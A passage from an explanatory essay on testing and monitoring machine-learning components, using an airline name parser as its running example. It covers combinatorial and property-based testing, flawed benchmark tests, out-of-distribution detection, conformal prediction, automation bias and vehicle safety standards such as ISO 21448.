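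Larger combinations require many more tests. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a device has 20 settings with ten possible values each. A tester can cover every pair of values with 180 tests, but needs roughly 20,000 to cover every combination of four, which is a lot to run by hand but not by computer. Trying every combination of all 20 settings would take 10^20 tests.

There are several reasons not to treat six as a firm limit:

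- Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. Complicated failures may be harder to describe, so the other 233 may include more of them.
- People had to notice and explain each failure before anyone could count its conditions. A failure that needs eight conditions is less likely to happen twice and more likely to remain unexplained.
- NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive". It covers six studies, and in one of them researchers had planted the errors themselves.

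None of these six studies examined a learned component. In ordinary software, the conditions usually correspond to decisions in the code, and few failures depend on many decisions at once. A model's output may depend a little on every letter of the name, so its errors may not depend on only a few conditions. Combinatorial testing is still a sensible way to choose varied entries for the parser, but passing all combinations of six conditions would be much weaker evidence than it is for ordinary software.

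### Whether testers share the designers' assumptions

All of these methods depend on someone's idea of what might go wrong. If the designers didn't think of names like Amr, the testers may not either, as happened with titles in TUI's acceptance tests. The table shows how well each method would work if no tester had thought of such names.

| Method | What a person supplies | Would it reveal the error? |
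| --- | --- | --- |
| Slices | The groups to measure | No |
| Simple cases | Lists of names | Only if a list happens to include one |
| Metamorphic testing | A relation | Yes, if the old bookings include one and the two answers differ |
| Fuzzing | The form of the input | No, because nothing crashes |
| Property-based testing | A generator and a property | Yes, if the generator makes up names and sometimes omits the title |
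| Combinatorial testing | The conditions | No |

The objection is therefore strongest against methods that start from a list. A tester who uses property-based testing doesn't need to have heard of Amr, but can still build the same oversight into the generator. If the tester assumes that agents always add a title, and writes the generator to do the same, it will never produce the entry that fails.

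Combinatorial testing has a similar weakness, because it can only combine the values that a tester chooses. In the LogiGear Magazine interview *D. Richard Kuhn*, Kuhn said that choosing test values is critical unless a variable has only a few possible ones. A single unusual value caused some famous failures. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's, which caused a number conversion to fail.

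Language models don't remove the problem either. In Naziri's study, the agent took the property from documentation in 78% of its tests, and Maaz instructs the agent to test only behavior explicitly claimed in the code. These are sensible precautions against false alarms. But if the documentation says that the parser removes a title from the end of the name, an agent could test for this, and software that shortens Amr to A would pass. Such tests can find differences between a program and its documentation, but not an assumption that both share.

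Some evidence suggests that people outside the original team help with testing. Microsoft's team found new bugs in a well-tested product after outsiders gave them a list of abilities to test. Inside knowledge was useful too, because the team thought of tests the outsiders had missed, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou". In the two-hour experiment, nearly all the participants were new to the task, and those with the list found more than twice as many bugs as those without it, so being new was evidently not enough on its own. Neither study compared designers with outsiders, or with people whom the errors affect.

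Earlier cases suggest that it is worth asking affected users about failures. Amr Eladawy knew about the problem with his name, and Kriesel was a customer who happened to check a floor plan. The airline could look for bookings in which staff had corrected a name by hand, and invite some of those passengers to try the parser before release. This would cost little and would supply test names that engineers would not have to invent. It would still miss passengers who never complained, and the airline would have to find them through monitoring after release.

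### When the tests are wrong

A correct program can fail a test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a real bug report, and a model's solution counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before the set came out in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI, which had created the benchmark, chose problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed from the original in some detail. For instance, one set of tests looked for a function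 called `get_annotation`, a name the problem never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and required work the description left out.

At least about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are therefore flawed. The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with. This choice also made the audit unlikely to find the opposite flaw, tests that accept wrong solutions, since a model would tend to pass those. OpenAI's own models compete on the benchmark, so it is not a neutral judge, but *SWE-bench Verified*, by the independent research organisation Epoch AI, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

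OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, apparently in part because it had memorized details that the tests required. The airline could have the same problem if its engineers added every failed test to the training data. The parser would then pass those tests whether or not it had become better at reading other names. The engineers should keep some tests out of training and use them only to decide on release.

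Wrong answers in the test data are a more serious danger for the airline. If the engineers take the "correct" names from old bookings, the passenger entered as ELADAWY/AMR will be recorded as A, an error made by the old software. A parser trained on those records would learn to make the same error and would score 100% on the slice of names like Amr, while a parser that read the names correctly would score zero. To avoid this, the engineers need to compare a sample of the records with passports. The sample has to include bookings where the parser and the old record agree, because a review of failed tests would skip them.

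## Detecting unforeseen cases in operation, and what safety standards require

Some errors will get past any set of tests, so an airline that releases the parser needs ways to catch them in use. Its software can hold back entries that look unusual or uncertain, compare the parser's answers with other records, and show those answers to people who know the correct ones. Safety standards for vehicles call for similar measures but let manufacturers decide how much evidence about unknown cases is enough.

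### Scoring how unusual an input is

*Out-of-distribution detection* scores each input by how closely it resembles the training data and flags inputs that score below a threshold. The simplest score is a classifier's highest softmax probability. Engineers might set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass. Raising it catches more of the unusual inputs but also flags more of the ordinary ones.

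Researchers compare scores using *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary input scores higher than a randomly chosen unusual one. An AUROC of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% is no better than guessing (*Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025).

Most of the tests use pictures. The table shows the AUROC of three methods when the ordinary inputs come from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The unusual inputs are either handwritten digits or photographs from CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten other categories. The first two rows come from *RankOOD* (2025) and the third from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses a different underlying model trained on pictures and text.

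| Method | Handwritten digits | Similar photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest probability | 76% | 78% |
| MDSEns | 98% | 44% |
| Method from 2026 | 99.97% | 84% |

MDSEns detects digits almost perfectly but does worse than guessing on similar photographs, so testing it only on digits would mislead an engineer choosing a method. The 2026 method is better at both but still has trouble with similar photographs. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on larger photographs. Its method was much better at detecting very different pictures, especially textures, but consistently worse on one set of similar ones.

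A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still make many mistakes. In *AOE* (2026), the highest-probability score averaged an AUROC of about 80% on similar photographs, but a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified 55% of the other.

False alarms can also outnumber correct detections because unusual inputs are rare. Suppose 30 of 10,000 bookings are unusual, and a detector catches 27 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Staff would have to check about 526 bookings to find the 27.

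A detector for the parser would probably flag a name in Arabic script or a string of 60 consonants, but it would be much less likely to flag ELADAWY/AMR, whose letters and length are ordinary.

### Withholding uncertain answers

An airline can also have the parser abstain when it is unsure of its answer, even when the input looks ordinary. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) defines two quantities that engineers have to balance. *Coverage* is the share of inputs the system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers.

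Suppose the parser makes 80 errors in 10,000 bookings in live use. If the airline withholds the 500 bookings with the lowest confidence and has staff check them, it catches 40 of the errors. The other 9,500 bookings contain the remaining 40, so their error rate is 0.42% instead of 0.80%. Withholding 500 bookings at random would catch only about four errors. The last two rows of the table are invented to show what usually happens as the airline withholds more.

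| Bookings withheld | Errors caught | Errors left | Error rate on the rest | Extra checks per extra error caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 0.80% | – |
| 500 | 40 | 40 | 0.42% | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 0.33% | 50 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 20 | 0.25% | 100 |

Where to stop checking depends on what an error costs. In 1970, Chow showed that the best rule is a confidence threshold set by the cost of abstaining, according to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026). If a wrong ticket costs the airline as much as 30 checks, it should withhold a booking when the chance of an error is above 1 in 30. On average, checking is worthwhile for the first 500 bookings but not for the next 500.

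The 40 errors that remain are the ones the parser was confident about. If most of them involve names like Amr, the airline's average has improved but passengers with those names are no better off. The calculation also assumes that staff correct every error they are given.

A classifier's confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether its answer is correct when the inputs change. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested classifiers on increasingly distorted pictures and on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the change grew more severe, accuracy at each level of coverage (the share of inputs the classifier answers) fell further below what a perfect ranking of the answers would have achieved. Abstention no longer separated easy inputs from difficult ones, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong".

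### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will include the right answer. It needs a *calibration set* of inputs with known answers, held out from training. For each input, engineers calculate a score that is high when the right answer fits badly, such as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to that answer.

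Suppose the airline has 999 calibration bookings and wants the set to include the right answer 95% of the time. It sorts the 999 scores and uses the 950th lowest as the threshold. For each new booking, the parser returns every reading scoring at or below the threshold. If the new booking comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the calibration scores. It therefore has a 95% chance of ranking in the first 950, which would put the right answer in the returned set.

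For n calibration inputs and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score in place (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The set then includes the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. If no two scores are equal, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), as *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) notes. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model usually produces larger sets.

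This could help with Eladawy's name. If the parser returned both "A, Mr" and "Amr, no title", the booking software could ask the agent which was right. But the guarantee holds only on average over all bookings, a weakness that *CLEAR* (2025) points out. If names like Amr made up 0.3% of bookings, the parser could leave out the right reading for every one of them and still reach 95% overall.

The guarantee also depends on *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the calibration inputs and the new one would not change the probabilities. The guarantee no longer holds if the new inputs differ from the calibration data. Suppose the sets include the right reading for 98% of familiar names and 68% of unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar names make up 10% of bookings, the average is 95%. If a new route to Cairo raises their share to 40%, the average falls to 86%, although the parser treats each kind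 of name as before. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the same effect.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that conformal prediction's guarantee held for test images like the calibration images, but failed when either the images or the mix of diagnoses changed. Engineers can restore the guarantee by collecting a new calibration set. The set must contain cases from the new situation with known answers, so some patients or passengers will already have encountered the problem.

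After a shift in the data, prediction sets can include the right answer far less often. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined prediction tasks affected by COVID-19, with a target of including the right answer 90% of the time. On validation data, the sets did so between 84% and 99.9% of the time, depending on the task. After the shift, the range was 12% to 100%. Two statistical tests detected a shift in every task, but did not distinguish the tasks that failed badly from those that were unaffected. Adjusting the threshold over time restored the average rate, but made the sets much less informative. A set that contains nearly every possible answer is of little use, and *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) argues that a system should be able to abstain in such cases.

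### Comparing the answer with another record

A confident error is easier to catch with information that did not come from the model. TUI's software could have compared the number of children on the load sheet with the number on the flight plan, and withheld the load sheet if they differed too much. The airline could set the limit using past flights, for instance so that only 1% of correct load sheets exceed it, instead of leaving the commander to judge whether a difference was plausible.

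For a name, the other record might be the payment card, a frequent-flyer profile or the passport data that the airline collects before an international flight. If the check catches four errors in five, and does at least as well on errors to which the parser gave high confidence scores, it would reduce the 40 remaining errors to eight. However, a frequent-flyer profile created from an earlier booking may also list the name as "A".

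The airline can also show the parsed name to the passenger, who knows the correct name. In the usual airline format, however, the wrong record would still read ELADAWY/AMR, which looks correct to a passenger called Amr. Showing "First name: A" and "Title: Mr" on separate lines would make the error visible.

### How well people catch plausible errors

People who check a machine's answers often accept wrong ones. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. A passenger who reads "First name: A" and approves it makes an error of commission by following wrong output. An agent who overlooks a bad booking because the software didn't flag it makes an error of omission.

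To measure errors of commission, researchers can ask people for their own answer, show them the machine's, and count how many abandon a right answer for a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes this method. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design to compare people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and counted how often participants switched to follow incorrect AI advice. The rates in the two samples were 9.0% and 3.9%. These rates may understate the problem in ordinary use, because the participants had already committed to an answer, while passengers usually see the machine's answer first. The experiment also didn't measure errors of omission.

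Effort also affects whether people correct a system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took more work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A passenger who can correct a name on the screen is therefore more likely to do so than one who has to phone the airline.

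Experts may resist automation bias better than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants with little knowledge of the task and no stake in the result. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their own work, as they did in all four studies that found none. But the TUI commander was also an expert doing his own job, so expertise is not enough when the wrong answer has a believable explanation.

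*Trusting the Tool* also summarises research on what helps people detect errors. Explanations can make people rely on AI even more, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than doing the whole task. A note such as "we read MR as your title" would make the answer that easy to check. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance. The airline could ask passengers to type their first name as it appears in the passport, then automatically compare it with the parsed name. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that results conflict on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse.

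Checking issued tickets is also hard because only about one in 240 is wrong (40 errors in 9,500 bookings). A staff member who approved every ticket would be right 99.6% of the time. The airline could occasionally add bookings with known errors to measure how many the staff catch.

### Gradual release and reports from passengers

A gradual release limits the harm from errors that nobody has found yet. An airline with a million bookings a year takes about 77,000 in four weeks. If the parser gets 0.3% of them wrong, releasing it for all bookings would affect about 230 passengers in that time. Releasing it for 1% of bookings would affect about two, and the airline could then return to the old software.

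But a small release can easily miss a silent failure. If one affected passenger in ten complains, the airline has only about a 20% chance of receiving even one complaint in the four weeks. It shouldn't treat a lack of complaints as a sign that the software works, and should compare a random sample of names with passports. Running the old and new software side by side would show where their results differ, but it would miss the error in Amr's name if both return A.

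Affected passengers also need somebody who can correct the record. Eladawy's travel agents and airlines each trusted their own screens, and he had nobody to settle the disagreement. An airline could avoid such disputes by storing the agent's original entry next to the parsed name, so that staff could see what had happened and engineers could find other passengers with the same problem. A correction also has to reach every system that received the wrong name and persist in later bookings. American Airlines' 101-year-old passenger appeared as a baby again a year after the first mistake.

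Each report can become a test, but a test for the single entry ELADAWY/AMR would do little to catch errors with the names Yasir or Alexandr. The engineers should work out which assumption failed, then generate many names that break it, with and without a separate title. They should also search past bookings for the same error. These steps mostly protect against repeats. In Wu's review of 15 incidents, the existing checks would have fully prevented none, but checks written afterwards would have at least partly prevented 13.

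### How ISO 21448 treats unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), is a standard for carmakers on hazards that arise even when nothing is broken. It covers systems that rely on complex sensors and software to understand their surroundings. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The cause may be a limit of the technology or an incomplete specification. The standard also covers remote assistance that can lead to a hazard, which would include the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

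The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The table applies these groups to the braking system.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Engineers know that a certain sign makes the car brake | Engineers have tested a sign and the car ignores it |
| Unknown | A sign that nobody has tested would make the car brake | A sign that nobody has tested would cause no trouble |

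Engineers try to find unknown hazardous scenarios, then change the system so that those scenarios are no longer hazardous. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of each group of scenarios shows how many it contains, not how much risk they pose. One undiscovered sign on a busy motorway could pose more risk than a hundred signs that engineers have dealt with.

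The manufacturer must define an *acceptance criterion*, which states what level of risk is reasonable, and a *validation target*, a test result that would show the system meets the criterion. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's braking example, in which the system must not brake unnecessarily more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If A is the highest acceptable rate per kilometre and α is the permitted chance of passing a system that exceeds it, the car must drive −ln(α)/A kilometres without braking unnecessarily.

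For instance, if human drivers caused one such collision every 500,000 km and α were 5%, the test would take about 1.5 million km. This is the 3/n rule applied to distance. If the car brakes wrongly even once, it fails, and the engineers cannot simply extend the test. They may have to change the system and start again.

The standard allows a shorter test if most false braking is harmless. If only one false braking in 50 led to a collision, the car could brake wrongly once every 10,000 km, and the test would shrink to about 30,000 km. The test would then depend heavily on the one-in-50 figure. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, object that such figures can depend on the car itself. In their example, a car designed to follow other vehicles spends more time behind trucks, so data from other cars may understate its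 risk from ice falling off a truck. They also criticise the calculation for considering one kind of hazardous behaviour at a time, when several can lead to the same injury.

For unknown scenarios, the standard recommends exploring real traffic and testing a fleet over a long period. The 2022 edition added a section on operation after release, which requires manufacturers to define a process for monitoring cars in the field. This can include checking whether their original risk estimate was accurate.

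### Standards for AI and the EU's Article 15

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, deals with AI in cars, mainly machine learning. It describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that the risk is reasonable, but doesn't detail specific AI methods. According to ISO, the draft also covered data quality, system design and testing. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the framework to an object-detection model. ISO has listed ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision since February 2026.

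UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL explains that the standard prescribes the topics the argument must address. Some items are compulsory, such as a log of hazards, but assessors mainly examine whether the case is reasonably complete and well formed. UL Standards & Engagement describes a US bill that would require safety cases for automated trucks operating between states. Manufacturers would have to show that these trucks are at least as safe as trucks without automation.

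Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. High-risk systems include some used in hiring, education and medical devices, but an airline's name parser would probably not count. Cars largely fall under separate EU rules on vehicle approval.

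These duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027, as the European Commission noted when it proposed a delay. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to the law firm VdA. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* confirms that the proposed delay covered Article 15.

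### Whether a standard should say how much evidence is enough

Critics complain that these documents require an argument about unknown cases without specifying how much evidence it needs. Putze and colleagues found the binding requirements of ISO 21448 abstract, and none of the three clauses they examined requires a manufacturer to quantify risk. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but sets no thresholds. According to Putze and colleagues, German rules nevertheless accept compliance with ISO 21448 as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment of an autonomous vehicle.

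Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, also considers the underlying goal, "absence of unreasonable risk", too weak. In his view, it means only that a car is not dangerous enough to be recalled. He compares it to food that is non-toxic but not necessarily edible.

Supporters can reply that no single number would suit every system. A parking aid and a driverless taxi need different amounts of testing, and a fixed distance would reward companies for testing on easy roads. UL 4600 deliberately leaves such choices to the manufacturer. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said of the standard in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how engineers working under ISO 21448 can still set numbers later, by turning an overall criterion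 into measurable targets for each class of scenario, with stated levels of confidence.

Although that is a good reason not to prescribe one distance for every car, it doesn't justify letting manufacturers avoid numbers altogether. Targets for each class of scenario also don't help with scenarios that nobody has thought to classify. For those, engineers have to rely mainly on driving in real traffic, and there is no accepted figure for how much driving is enough, as Betschinske and colleagues note. In research funded by the car-parts company Continental, they assessed ten ways to shorten such tests. All had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

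A standard could require each manufacturer to state the rate of harm it considers acceptable and justify that choice. The manufacturer would also give the evidence that its cars meet that rate and list any assumptions that shortened the tests. It could also report a Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next hazardous scenario its cars meet will be of a kind it has never recorded.
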